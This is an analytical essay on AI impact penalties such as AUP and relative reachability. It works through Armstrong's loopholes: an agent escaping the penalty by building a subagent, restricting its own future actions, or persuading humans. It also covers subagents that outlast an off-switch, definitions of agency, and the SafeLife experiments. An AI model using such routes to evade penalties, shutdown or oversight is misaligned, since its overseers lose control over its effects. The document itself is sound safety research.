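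Shah's reason was that an agent isn't pursuing its auxiliary goals, so its prospects for them shift as it gains or loses power. This makes those prospects a good proxy for power, though one that subagents can cheat. The agent's own reward, R0, doesn't work this way, because an agent that already plans perfectly for R0 in a predictable world learns nothing new about its prospects as it carries out its plan. Shah argued that penalising the agent's own goal then amounts to telling it to optimise for R0 but not for long-term R0. Shah thought this resembled two simpler ideas, choosing at random among reasonably good actions and stopping at a good enough result, and preferred those.

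Turner defended the idea with the example of a factory manager whose employer says, "make me a lot of paperclips this month", and threatens dismissal for any increase in production capacity. The manager can still plan ahead and prevent problems. Shah answered that this makes sense only because people already know roughly what "production capacity" means. It isn't clear whether the manager may repair a broken machine, have staff work longer hours, or switch to a steel that produces fewer defects. It is even less clear how an agent could work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. Turner called these good questions and left them for a later post.

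Krakovna's other objection was that the design can't avoid side effects even in principle. Suppose an AI in a biology laboratory is rewarded for designing new viruses. Reading textbooks makes it better at this, so it is penalised. Letting a virus escape and kill most of humanity might not make it any better, in which case the penalty would be zero. A penalty for losing the ability to achieve random goals could apply here, since the pandemic would make a great many goals harder to reach. Krakovna also doubted that superintelligent systems would cause damage mainly by seeking power, because the world is fragile enough for a catastrophe to happen without anyone taking it over.

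Turner largely accepted that the design would handle ordinary side effects badly, and called it wildly inappropriate for SafeLife, a set of test worlds in which an agent can wreck patterns of living cells. Turner meant the design for superintelligent agents, and argued that these would avoid breaking vases as long as people had power over them. In Turner's view, power-seeking had to be solved first, and random auxiliary rewards couldn't solve it because a subagent could hold them constant. This reply addresses the complaint about vases better than the one about the virus, since an agent may cause an accident without expecting to be held responsible.

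Krakovna said that the off-switch world was far from a sufficient test. A useful environment would allow three outcomes: putting a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, doing so while taking over the world, and doing nothing. The agent would have to achieve the first rather than jump between the other two as λ changed. Turner agreed that such tests were worth doing and accepted that the equations didn't work as well as hoped.

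Later, a reader asked how an agent under equation 5 could make a paperclip, when its first step is only to move an arm towards the wire. Turner replied that the agent doesn't need a reward on every step to follow a plan, but agreed that the formula penalises it for moving towards its objective. Over the intervening year, Turner had come to think that penalising average gains across a set of auxiliary goals gives more sensible incentives than penalising gains at the agent's own goal. This returns to the kind of measure that Armstrong's original S defeats. Turner still thought there might be a good way to penalise an agent for becoming better at its own goal, but was pessimistic about finding a simple formula.

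### If reward is not the goal

Turner has since added a warning to the 2020 post, saying that the post mistakenly treats a reward function as specifying an agent's goal. On Turner's later view, reward in training works more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained agent's goals depend on what those changes produce, and they need not include getting reward.

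This undercuts the central step of the repair. The inequality between V_R0 and V_AUP still holds, but it explains why an agent wouldn't want power only if the agent maximises the penalised reward. An agent trained on R0 might end up with a different goal and seek power for that, and V_R0 wouldn't measure its progress. Armstrong's construction also assumes a maximiser. A trained agent won't necessarily look for S just because it could build one without penalty, but if it happened to build S with a spare turn, the penalty would give training no signal against it.

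Both arguments still hold for an agent that computes the best plan for a written objective and carries it out. Most of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 worked this way, planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world.

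## Escaping the penalty without a subagent

The spare turn that defeated Turner's own-reward penalty works because A arranges its future so that the comparison inside the penalty never changes. Armstrong describes a more general fault towards the end of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower it by restricting its later options. It can restrict itself physically, change its own programme, or close off some future possibility. A doesn't need S for any of this, though a subagent lets it adjust the restrictions very finely.

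### The robot that cannot turn

Armstrong's example uses the two corridors again, with a fixed baseline and a penalty on gains. A normally avoids the short corridor because it passes beside the red button, where V_R would rise from 0.430 to 0.9. Suppose A can first disable its own ability to turn while walking. It can then no longer step aside onto the red button, so V_R never rises above the baseline. If the restriction takes no time to impose, A walks straight through and presses the blue button on turn 9, which is worth 0.387. That is more than A earned by taking the long corridor (0.052) or by building an S that took five turns to assemble (0.229).

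Lowering V_R through self-restriction works only against a penalty on gains. V_R is the most A could collect under any policy open to it, so removing policies can lower V_R but never raise it. With a fixed baseline, self-restriction can therefore reduce a penalty on gains but never a penalty on losses. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so self-restriction cannot defeat it, just as S could not. Against a penalty that counts both gains and losses, A needs a more exact restriction that keeps V_R level.

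Naiff and Goel also call the subagent a symptom of a more general issue, but they give a different example, in which the agent could persuade a human to do its bidding. They compare this to the problem of keeping an AI confined when it can talk to its guards. The agent doesn't have to build a human helper, and if it is good at persuasion, its baseline already includes that ability. But a human is harder to programme than S, and a human who would press the red button when asked raises V_R just as an obedient S does.

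### Paying to have fewer choices

In July 2020, Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* called this fault time inconsistency, a term from economics. An agent is time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward at one time to limit its choices at a later time. Armstrong expects a sensible agent never to do this, except in game theory and some puzzles about observers. A time-inconsistent agent can be exploited, because anyone able to impose the limits can demand reward for doing so, and the agent gets nothing else in return.

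The familiar kind of time-inconsistency comes from changing preferences. A person who wants to save next month's wages, but knows they will want to spend the money when it arrives, may have it paid into an account they can't touch. Lattimore and Hutter note that some ways of discounting the future make agents' preferences change over time this way. A constant discount factor γ doesn't, because the relative weight of any two future turns stays the same no matter when the agent considers them.

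*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) studies planners who overweight the present and know it. It models a plan as a network of possible steps, and deleting a small fraction of them can bring such a planner's performance much closer to that of an unbiased one. Unlike Armstrong's robot, which removes steps it would never have taken, these planners gain by removing steps that would have tempted them.

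### Eight steps, 46 steps, or a block

The July example is another grid world, in which a robot can move north, south, east or west, or do nothing. It gets a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is p, given the first time it stands on a red button. The penalty is AUP's with the stepwise inaction baseline, so a move that takes the robot from n to m steps from the red button is penalized by p|γⁿ − γᵐ|.

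The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes eight steps. It runs east for four steps to a square three steps north of the red button, then continues for four more and ends seven steps from the red button again. The long route takes 46 steps and goes as far as 30 steps from the red button before ending seven steps from it.

Armstrong adds up the penalties along each route without discounting them, so most of the terms cancel. The total is 2p(γ³ − γ⁷) for the short route and 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) for the long one. He describes the long route as having the lower penalty, but at γ = 0.9 his sums give 0.501p for the short route and 0.872p for the long one. The long route has the lower penalty only if γ is below about 0.84. This mismatch arises because he discounts the reward but not the penalties. If a penalty on turn n is also multiplied by 0.9ⁿ, the total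 is 0.320p for the short route and 0.233p for the long one, so the long route has the lower penalty, as he intended.

The long route is never the best choice either way. A reward large enough to outweigh the long route's penalties after 46 turns of discounting would outweigh the short route's penalties many times over. So the robot chooses between the short route and staying put, and with discounted penalties it takes the short route if r is above about 0.74p.

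Armstrong then lets the robot, as a free action, block itself from moving south for the next n turns, with n greater than 30. The quickest way to the red button is then to walk until it is directly north of the button, wait for the block to end and go south three times, which takes n + 3 turns. The robot incurs one penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³) when it imposes the block. After that it can walk to the blue button without further penalty, because a step east doesn't change how soon it could reach the red button while the block lasts.

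With a 31-turn block, the single penalty is 0.450p, which beats the short route under Armstrong's undiscounted sum but not under the discounted one, because the robot incurs the whole penalty at the start. A twelve-turn block is enough to cover the walk, and its penalty is only 0.272p. A five-turn block lowers the total penalty further, since it removes the penalties on the way towards the red button and leaves only those on the way past it.

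| Plan (γ = 0.9) | Reward | Penalties, undiscounted | Penalties, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.430r | 0.501p | 0.320p |
| Long route | 0.008r | 0.872p | 0.233p |
| Block for 31 turns, then short route | 0.430r | 0.450p | 0.450p |
| Block for 12 turns, then short route | 0.430r | 0.272p | 0.272p |
| Block for 5 turns, then short route | 0.430r | 0.299p | 0.177p |
| Permanent four-turn delay, then short route | 0.430r | 0 | 0 |

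The last row uses a finer restriction. Suppose the robot changes its programme so that it can move south only if it announced the move four turns earlier. From the start, it could announce the move, walk east for four turns and then go south three times, so the red button is still seven turns away. The button is also seven turns away from every other square on the short route, because the robot would have to wait four turns before going south. V_R therefore never changes, and the robot presses the blue button without penalty, however large p is.

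The robot would give up as much as 0.320p to have this delay installed, even though the delay only restricts its ability to go south, which it never wanted to do. Armstrong describes this as constraining the robot's counterfactual actions, the ones it would take if it had a different goal. The penalty is calculated from those actions, so restricting them can reduce it.

Inaction rollouts make little difference. Armstrong suggested in a footnote that a rollout would shrink the penalty by one factor of γ per turn. Turner corrected this, noting that a rollout adds no further discount because it compares the optimal values after both futures have idled for the same time. If the rollout idles for nine turns before measuring, the robot can block itself for 21 turns instead of 12, and the penalty is again 0.272p. The permanent delay works without any change.

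### Why the baseline is not the cause

Armstrong's example responded to Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which had argued a few days earlier for moving away from the stepwise baseline. Armstrong commented there that the stepwise penalty was time-inconsistent, but his own post extends the argument to the other baselines. With a starting-state or inaction baseline, the robot incurs a penalty of p|γ⁷ − γⁿ| on every turn it spends n steps from the red button. On the short route, these penalties total 0.623p after discounting. The four-turn delay removes them too, because it keeps the robot exactly seven turns from the button throughout.

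On 9 July, in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong considered whether the inconsistency arises because the stepwise baseline resets every turn or because the penalty contains an optimisation over the agent's own policies, as V_R does. He concluded that the optimisation was the cause.

He starts by writing the penalty as a function f(μ, 𝒜, s_t, s′_t), where μ is the environment, 𝒜 the set of actions open to the agent, s_t the current state and s′_t the baseline state. If the baseline is fixed, nothing the agent does affects s′_t. If 𝒜 also drops out of the formula, the penalty depends only on the current state, which makes it an ordinary reward function. An agent that maximises an ordinary reward with a constant discount factor will judge its later choices the same way it judges them now, so it can't gain by limiting them.

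With the stepwise baseline, s′_t depends on the previous state, so the penalty depends on two consecutive states. Many ordinary rewards also depend on two consecutive states without giving the agent a reason to restrict itself. Such a reason arises when 𝒜 appears in the penalty formula, as it does in AUP and relative reachability but not in twenty billion questions.

Time-consistency doesn't make a penalty safe from subagents, however, since S still defeats twenty billion questions under the stepwise baseline.

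Armstrong says a penalty without this optimisation is only "kinda" time-consistent, because the result depends on how the designer describes the world. When the robot can no longer go south, the designer can remove south from the action set 𝒜. Or the designer can leave 𝒜 alone and add a new state, identical to the old one except that pressing "south" has the same effect as doing nothing. In the second description 𝒜 never changes, so even AUP counts as an ordinary reward function and the robot counts as time-consistent. The robot still blocks itself, by moving to a state in which some actions don't work. Armstrong concludes that being a reward maximiser isn't enough to make an agent time-consistent in practice.

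For the "twenty billion questions" approach, the two descriptions agree as long as none of the chosen variables records the robot's own state. AUP's formal time-consistency gives a designer no protection.

### Whether the restriction counts

The Alignment Newsletter made a similar point when it summarised the July example. AUP's reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and such rewards normally produce time-consistent agents. The example is an exception because Armstrong puts the restriction outside the environment while still letting it affect the penalty. If the restriction is part of the environment, the state needs an extra variable recording whether the agent's actions are restricted, and the agent's reward then depends on that variable. The Newsletter's opinion was that intuitively nobody wants the reward to depend on this. That seems the more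 useful description of the fault, because the robot is acting rationally for a reward that gives it an incentive to be restricted.

A reader of the follow-up post doubted that such free actions exist. If an agent can break its own legs but the designer's model has no such action, the reader argued, then the problem is a wrong model, not a badly chosen reward. This is a fair objection to the word "free", but the permanent delay would still be worth having even if the robot had to spend one turn blocking itself. The blue button would then be worth 0.387r instead of 0.430r, and the penalties would still be zero.

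The same reader raised a better objection, that the trick depends on what calculates the penalty. If something outside the agent computed V_R as if the agent still had all its original actions, the delay would gain the robot nothing. The trick works only if the robot informs the calculator that its actions have changed. If the calculator accepts such messages, the reader saw no reason for the robot to stop at a delay. It could announce that it will follow one fixed policy from now on, whichever achieves its goal with the least penalty.

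In that extreme case, V_R is a maximum over a single option, so it equals the amount of R that the robot will collect. The penalty on the agent's abilities becomes a penalty on its effects, the only kind that remained after A built an independent S.

Calculating V_R from the original actions looks like a sensible defence against a robot that edits its own programme. It is harder to apply to everything else the robot could do. Instead of giving up southward moves, the robot could build a wall along the south side of its path, or lock a door and throw away the key. These are changes to the world, the sort of thing the penalty is meant to measure, so it shouldn't ignore them. The designer would have to decide where the agent ends and the world begins. The defence also doesn't apply to S, whose actions were never among A's.

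Turner thought that time-inconsistency pointed to a key problem in impact measurement. He wrote that solving it without bringing back interference or offsetting would move the field much closer to dealing with subagents. But he added that the incentive is sometimes good. If reaching the main goal would also make an agent better at its auxiliary goals, the agent may accept a small loss to gain specialised power instead of general power. For example, a paperclip maker that buys a press useful only for paperclips, instead of a general machine shop, has restricted itself in the way a designer would want.

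Whether self-restriction is welcome depends on how much of the agent's power it covers. The press leaves its owner unable to do many things, while the four-turn delay covers only the red button. A could use the same trick in the teleporter world, where the designer chose the red button to stand for the power to go anywhere. A starts three turns from that button, two to walk to a glowing square and one to jump. If it arranges that reaching the red button always takes three turns from the moment it decides to go, V_R stays at 0.729Ω. A can then walk onto the glowing square without penalty, gain the power to teleport, and press the blue button on turn 3, ten turns sooner than S did. It can still go anywhere else at once, and has given up only quick access to the red button.

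## Penalising what an agent could do or what happens in the world

The robot that delays its own moves and the robot that builds S both escape AUP because the penalty measures what one particular agent can achieve, not actions or effects as such. In the world with two corridors, A incurs a penalty for standing beside the red button, but none when an S that ignores A stands there.

### Where the formula mentions A

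AUP with the stepwise baseline depends on A in two places. Marking them in the general formula gives

D = Σ_k w_k f(V_k^A(s) − V_k^A(s′_A))

V_k^A is the most that A could get for goal k with the actions open to it, and s′_A is the state that would have followed if A had done nothing on its last turn. A can therefore manipulate the penalty through its abilities or through its last action:

| How A escapes | What it exploits | Works with a fixed baseline? | Works if the penalty measures events? |
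|---|---|---|---|
| A idles while S works | Last action | No | Yes |
| S passes the red button and ignores A | Abilities | Yes | No |
| S carries A in a box and promises to obey it | Abilities | Yes | No |
| A delays its own southward moves | Abilities | Yes | No |

The conditional programme that lets A build S also exploits A's abilities, because S reacts to what A would do if it pursued an auxiliary goal. The spare turn that defeated Turner's own-reward penalty exploits the last action, because S's programme makes one idle turn harmless.

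A fixed inaction baseline also mentions A, but since nothing A does now can change it, this mention gives A nothing to exploit.

The formula can single A out because reinforcement learning separates the agent from its environment. The agent is a list of available actions, and everything else is environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and affect it only through fixed channels. Its main example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run, though a computer could run every environment it deals with. The leading theories of rational agency all make the same assumption, according to the paper. The assumption fits poorly when a robot assembles another robot from parts on the floor. S's actions aren't on A's list, so the formula treats S as part of the environment.

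### Counting S's abilities as well

The obvious remedy is to add S's abilities to the penalty, but Armstrong rejected this because the designer would first have to define what counts as a subagent.

Armstrong had described difficulties with subagents years earlier in *The subagent problem is really hard*, a short 2015 post mainly about switching AIs off. Installing an off-switch is easy, and Armstrong thought a designer could make an AI willing to let people use it. But switching the AI off achieves little once it has built subagents to carry on its task. Limits on resources fail in a similar way, because an AI restricted to a certain number of computer cycles can use them to build a subagent that has no such restriction.

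Armstrong then asks what would count as a subagent. Candidates include a corporation, an employee, a person the AI has seduced, and a thousand pieces of code that run on different computers and occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it might be conceptual art or a slow computer. A sufficiently infectious meme could turn all of humanity into subagents.

The best definition Armstrong had found was that subagents are reactive intelligences able to plan. Their presence would show in how the world responds to accidents. A meteor heading for Earth should have a large influence on the future, but it will have little if there are subagents to divert it. Armstrong saw two faults in this definition. An AI facing it would programme its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition tests. The definition also leaves room for strange exceptions, such as an alien agent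 on the meteor that will transform the solar system only if it detects no subagent on Earth. Such an exception could reverse the definition completely. In *Tackling the subagent problem*, a post from January 2016, he added that an imperfect definition is an excuse to build a subagent that gets around it.

Even a perfect list of subagents wouldn't settle what each of them could do. Armstrong's boulder, for example, has no policy to vary. One reply is that a boulder has no unused power, so it could achieve only what it will achieve. This reply works less well for an S with a hard-wired programme, which also has only one policy but responds to what it sees and can deal with circumstances that A didn't foresee.

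### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent more exactly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if its customers became more sensitive to price.

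Their simplest example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and goes left or right, but the floor is icy, and the mouse slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it starts going left.

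A change in behaviour isn't enough evidence by itself, so the experimenter also cuts the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. If moving the cheese then no longer affects the choice, the mouse had been choosing for the sake of what followed. A similar test separates what an agent wants from what it uses. The mouse stops caring where the ice is once that has no bearing on getting the cheese, so the ice's position is only a means. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that labels every variable in a causal model. They prove that it finds the right agents and goals under assumptions that include agents always choosing optimally.

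The boulder isn't an agent on this definition, because it would still roll to the blue button if someone rewired the buttons so that only the red one earned R0. A hard-wired S would also still go to the blue one. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt if its heater begins to cool the room, and that most policies aren't agents once they have finished training, because they are frozen. S's programme can watch what A does, walk around obstacles and wait for the right moment to act, and still be a single fixed policy. A penalty that counted only the abilities of agents would leave out such an S, which would give A another reason to hard-wire it. A already has a reason to do so, because a hard-wired programme helps to keep V_R steady while A builds S.

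The definition gives a different answer if the system includes the process that created it. If the thermostat's designers had known that the heater cooled the room, they would have made a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues think this wider system is often the relevant one for detecting goal-directed behaviour. By the same reasoning, S and A together are an agent, because A would have programmed S to press the red button if pressing that button had given the reward.

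But the boulder and A together also form an agent, because A would have rolled the boulder somewhere else had the effects been different. Armstrong had asked what distinguishes the boulder from a robot whose programme fixes its path, and on this definition nothing does. The same test applies to his other puzzles. An employee or a meme is part of the wider system if A would have given other orders or spread another idea had the effects been different, and so is a wall or paperclip that A makes on purpose. The test identifies whatever A does deliberately, but it doesn't measure how much power any of it has, as the remedy required.

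Kenton and colleagues also found that their algorithm merges agents that want the same thing. In an assistance game, a human knows what they want, a robot has to infer it from the human's behaviour, and both get the same reward. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. The researchers hope to correct this, but it would help a penalty treat A and S as one agent, since both pursue R0. A could avoid being merged with S by giving S a slightly different goal, such as lighting a lamp that comes on when someone presses the blue button. A person who shared A's goal would also count as part of A, so A would be penalised whenever that person became more capable.

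The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out a decision but includes a variable the decision directly affects, the algorithm labels that variable as the decision. A designer who wanted to put the test into a penalty would have to choose the variables before knowing what A will build S from. The algorithm also needs experiments that change how each variable works, which are easy in a simulation but hard in the real world. These are modest problems for Kenton and colleagues, who wanted to analyse existing systems. They are more serious for a penalty, because A gains by building something that fails the test.

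### Removing the comparison with inaction

A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* blamed the loophole mainly on the term Q_R(s, ∅) and asked what would happen if the designer deleted it. This repair would not require a definition of a subagent. Without the term, A would be penalised for all of its attainable utility on every turn, even when it did nothing.

The commenter saw the drawback at once, which is that A would want to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal. Suppose R gives a reward of 1 when anyone presses the red button. A is eight moves away, and a person three moves away is walking towards it. If A does nothing this turn, the person gets to within two moves and V_R is 0.81, because A only has to wait. If A shuts a door in the person's way, V_R is 0.430, which is what A could get by walking there itself. Comparing the two resulting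 states gives these penalties:

| A's action | With the inaction term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.81 |
| Shut the door | 0.38 | 0.43 |

A incurs a penalty of 0.38 for getting in the person's way when the inaction term is included, but getting in the way reduces its penalty by 0.38 when the term is left out.

Turner corrected the commenter, saying the change would stop people from actually pursuing R, and only if A could observe the whole state of the world. If A could observe only part of it, Turner thought the idea looked decent. The correction fits the corridor, where V_R stays the same if a person could press the button but doesn't plan to, just as it does if S ignores A.

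For the same reason, the repair does little about S. If S stays away from the red button and takes no orders, it adds nothing to V_R, however powerful it becomes. The repair also gives A a new reason to weaken itself, or to have S weaken it, since any reduction in V_R now reduces the penalty.

### Who is responsible for the vase

The commenter concluded that the penalty fails because it doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents. People draw such distinctions by assigning responsibility, as when a couple's son breaks a vase, to use the commenter's example. Who is responsible depends on the son's age and many other things, and societies have developed complicated rules for such cases. The commenter expected that a robust impact measure for complex environments would also have to include a lot of detail about the particular environment.

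Turner disagreed. He thought there was already evidence that simple measures worked in complex environments, and he called responsibility a "red herring" in impact measurement.

He had earlier tried to build responsibility into a penalty. His first impact measure gave the agent a whitelist of permitted changes to objects and penalised all others. This made agents clingy, meaning they also tried to stop other people from making changes that weren't on the list. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* tries to count only the effects the agent itself is responsible for.

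In one of its examples, an agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person who couldn't otherwise have broken it then decides to do so. If we compare this with a world in which the agent did nothing, the broken vase counts as the agent's effect. For each turn of the agent's plan, Turner's version identifies the effects that happen only if the agent takes that turn's action. The person behaves the same way whether or not the agent takes that action, so the effects of the person's own decision cancel out.

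This removes the clinginess, but an agent that isn't penalised for what people do can get them to do the damage, by threats if necessary. Turner saw a basic trade-off here. An agent penalised for everything that happens has a reason to take away other people's freedom to act, but if it isn't penalised for their choices, the designer has to assume that they can't be manipulated. He asked how anyone could distinguish, without a value judgement, between an agent forcing a person at gunpoint to break a vase and an agent acting in a way that leads the person to break it for their own reasons.

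A commenter on that post doubted one side of the trade-off, arguing that freezing people in place would itself be a large effect, so an agent held responsible for people's reactions might avoid influencing them instead.

By the time of AUP, Turner had stopped tracing events back to whoever caused them. If a penalty keeps the agent from gaining power, the designer doesn't need to decide who broke a vase. This is reasonable as long as the formula measures the agent's power correctly. Once the agent A has built a subagent S, the designer has to decide whether S's power belongs to A, which is again a question about responsibility.

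The inaction term also implies a rough judgement about responsibility. If someone dies while A stands idle, A incurs no penalty, because the death would have happened without A. Most people would accept that for a stranger's illness, but fewer would if A could have saved the person by pressing a button. Under the stepwise version of the same rule, A incurs no penalty even when S does the killing.

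### Measuring what happens

The alternative is to measure changes in the world regardless of who caused them, as twenty billion questions does. Armstrong makes the case for this in a 2015 post. He argues that most methods for reducing an AI's impact neither stop the AI from creating subagents nor require it to destroy them. But they aim to keep the AI from having much influence, directly or through anything it creates, so its subagents can't have much influence either. The designer doesn't have to decide whether a corporation or a meme is a subagent, because A incurs the penalty if either one changes the measured variables. The boulder needs no special treatment either, since only its effects count.

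This argument holds for event penalties that use a fixed baseline, but not for AUP, which Turner proposed three years after the 2015 post. AUP measures influence only by changes in A's own ability to achieve goals.

Armstrong already doubted in 2015 that the protection was robust. If the definition of "not having much influence" had a loophole, the subagents would still be there to exploit it. To control subagents, he preferred motivating the AI to make itself undetectable in the future. Such an AI would try to erase every trace of its existence, presumably including any remaining subagents.

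Measuring events also requires choosing which variables to track. In *Appendix*, Armstrong wrote that the impact measures he had designed "only worked in narrow circumstances" and needed tricks to get anything useful out of the AI. A penalty on changes in the world applies even to changes people want, such as a cure for cancer, which would alter a great many variables.

The original formula, which compares the probability of each combination of values with the AI on and with it off, also assumes the AI predicts the future fairly badly. A very good predictor would be nearly certain of one combination with the AI on and nearly certain of another with it off. The difference would then be close to 1, the highest possible, even if the two combinations differed only slightly in a single variable. The looser version, which compares expected values, avoids this because a small difference in a variable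 gives a small penalty.

The fixed inaction baseline has problems besides the incentive to offset. In the discussion under the clinginess post, Turner considered penalising any departure from what would have happened without the agent. He thought this might prevent manipulation, but wrote that it "basically locks us into a particular world-history".

It is also unclear what that other world contains. According to one comment there, designers usually imagine that the agent does nothing and people carry on as if they had forgotten about AI, but people would more likely decide the design had failed and try a different one. The baseline would then include the second AI's effects, and a penalty for departing from it would push the first AI to reproduce them.

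### Whether the state of the world is the right thing to measure

Turner's objection to measuring the world is more basic than these practical problems. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he argues that people wrongly assume impact is mainly about how much the world changes. He once believed something similar, that impact was closely related to changes in the identity of objects, as when a vase becomes a red vase.

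The post gives counterexamples in both directions. Being locked in a room, failing a critical exam or losing one's sight is a disaster for the person but changes few objects, while rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would change the universe enormously and matter to no one.

Turner also notes that someone with no idea what anything is made of would welcome a $20,000 bonus as much as a physicist would. If impact were a matter of changes in the world's state, he reasons, a person's sense of it should depend on what they think the world consists of. He recalls a period when his own picture of the world broke down and he was unsure what was a big deal, which he attributes to uncertainty about whether there was anything left to want, not confusion about which things had changed. He concludes that impact happens to agents, and that an event is impactful when it changes how well someone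 can get what they want. Something has to be physically different for this to happen, but most physical differences don't matter.

This is a persuasive account of what people mean by impact, but a weaker objection to twenty billion questions. That proposal uses variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka to detect when an AI does something very large, and it doesn't assume that anyone cares about the variables themselves. Penalising an AI for rearranging unreachable stars would be pointless but harmless.

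The exam and the loss of sight are more troubling, because an AI could ruin many lives without changing the measured variables much. AUP has the same weakness, since A could blind a stranger and its ability to reach its auxiliary goals may hardly change.

Turner's argument also doesn't lead directly to AUP. He claims that impact on people consists of changes in what they can achieve, while AUP measures what A can achieve. He connects the two through his catastrophic convergence conjecture, but the connection fails with S, because S can gain power while A's abilities don't change.

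A penalty on changes in people's own attainable utility would follow much more directly from the argument. It would treat A and S alike, since a person locked in a room is equally stuck whichever robot locked the door. But the designer would have to tell the AI what people want, and impact penalties are meant for cases where nobody can do that reliably.

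## Experiments, later designs and present AI agents

Turner tested AUP twice, with a different group of co-authors each time. The first test used small grid worlds in 2019, before Armstrong described the subagent problem, and the second used a much larger game a few months after he described it. AUP did well in both, but the agent could not build or instruct a second agent in either test, so the results are not evidence for or against Armstrong's argument.

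### The grid worlds of 2019

Turner and colleagues used five worlds, each built around one side effect. Depending on the world, the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. It could move in four directions or do nothing, and it had at most 20 turns. The agent got a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it caused the side effect, the researchers took 2 points off its final score, which the agent never saw.

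The AUP agents had 30 random auxiliary rewards. They learned the Q-values over 4,000 practice runs of random moves and 2,000 runs in which they mostly chose the action that looked best. Most then used these values to plan nine steps ahead. The table shows which agents got the best possible outcome in each world:

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
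| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Every penalty protected the crate and the person, whatever its baseline or summary function. Results differed in the other three worlds, and only the full version of AUP, with rollouts and the stepwise baseline, passed all five tests.

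A few things in these worlds move by themselves, but none of them takes instructions. When the agent touches the person, the person disappears, and when it touches the pallet, the pallet stops.

### SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life. Each square of a grid holds a living or dead cell, and the number of living neighbours determines whether a cell survives, dies or comes to life. The agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns rewards for tasks such as filling marked areas with grey cells or removing red ones. The reward ignores green cells, so any damage to green patterns is a side effect. Turner and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent.

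The 2019 worlds had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, far too many for an agent to learn a random reward for each one. So the agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. Another network spent a million steps learning its Q-values, and the agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the penalty, with λ rising from 0.001 to 0.1. These are the results compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

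| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells, easy version | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Add grey cells, more green patterns nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Add grey cells, with sources that create cells at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A simpler penalty on every difference from the starting position prevented more damage than AUP in two of the tasks where little moved by itself. But the agent earned less reward with it, and usually none with the random sources. AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, which surprised the researchers, and the agent stopped moving at the highest settings of λ.

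In the study, "spawn" refers only to creating cells. SafeLife is still closer to Armstrong's setting than the grid worlds are, because what the agent creates keeps changing after it walks away. A Game of Life pattern on an unlimited grid can carry out any computation, so in principle an agent that places cells could build a machine to work for it. Turner and colleagues report nothing like this, and it would be very surprising from an agent that saw only 25 by 25 squares at a time and trained for five million steps. SafeLife's designers, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, mentioned play with several agents as future work in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019).

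The study also used AUP without rollouts, the version in which A incurs no penalty for anything S does once S exists. However, a learned penalty differs from the formula Armstrong analysed. In his analysis, S escapes the penalty because Q_R(s, build) takes S's programme into account. In SafeLife, a network estimated the Q-values, and the researchers stopped training it before the agent began its task. Such a network has never been trained on S, so its estimates can't account for how S would react if A changed course. Its estimate for building S could be too high or too low, so the penalty would neither be reliably zero nor reliably deter A.

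Armstrong's corridor would be easy to programme as a test. Running it with a perfect planner would only confirm his arithmetic. Testing whether an agent that learns by trial and error ever finds the subagent trick would be more informative, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Two later reviews

Lindner and colleagues reviewed impact penalties a year after Armstrong's posts and did not mention subagents. They listed the choice of baseline, the measure of deviation, the policy used in rollouts and the weight λ as open problems. In one of their examples, an AI that runs a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction with a small amount of toxic waste over one with a larger amount of harmless waste, so the designer still has to specify which effects are bad. This problem is separate from who causes the effects. But the choices they list also determine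 how much S can do without penalty, so omitting subagents leaves a gap in the review.

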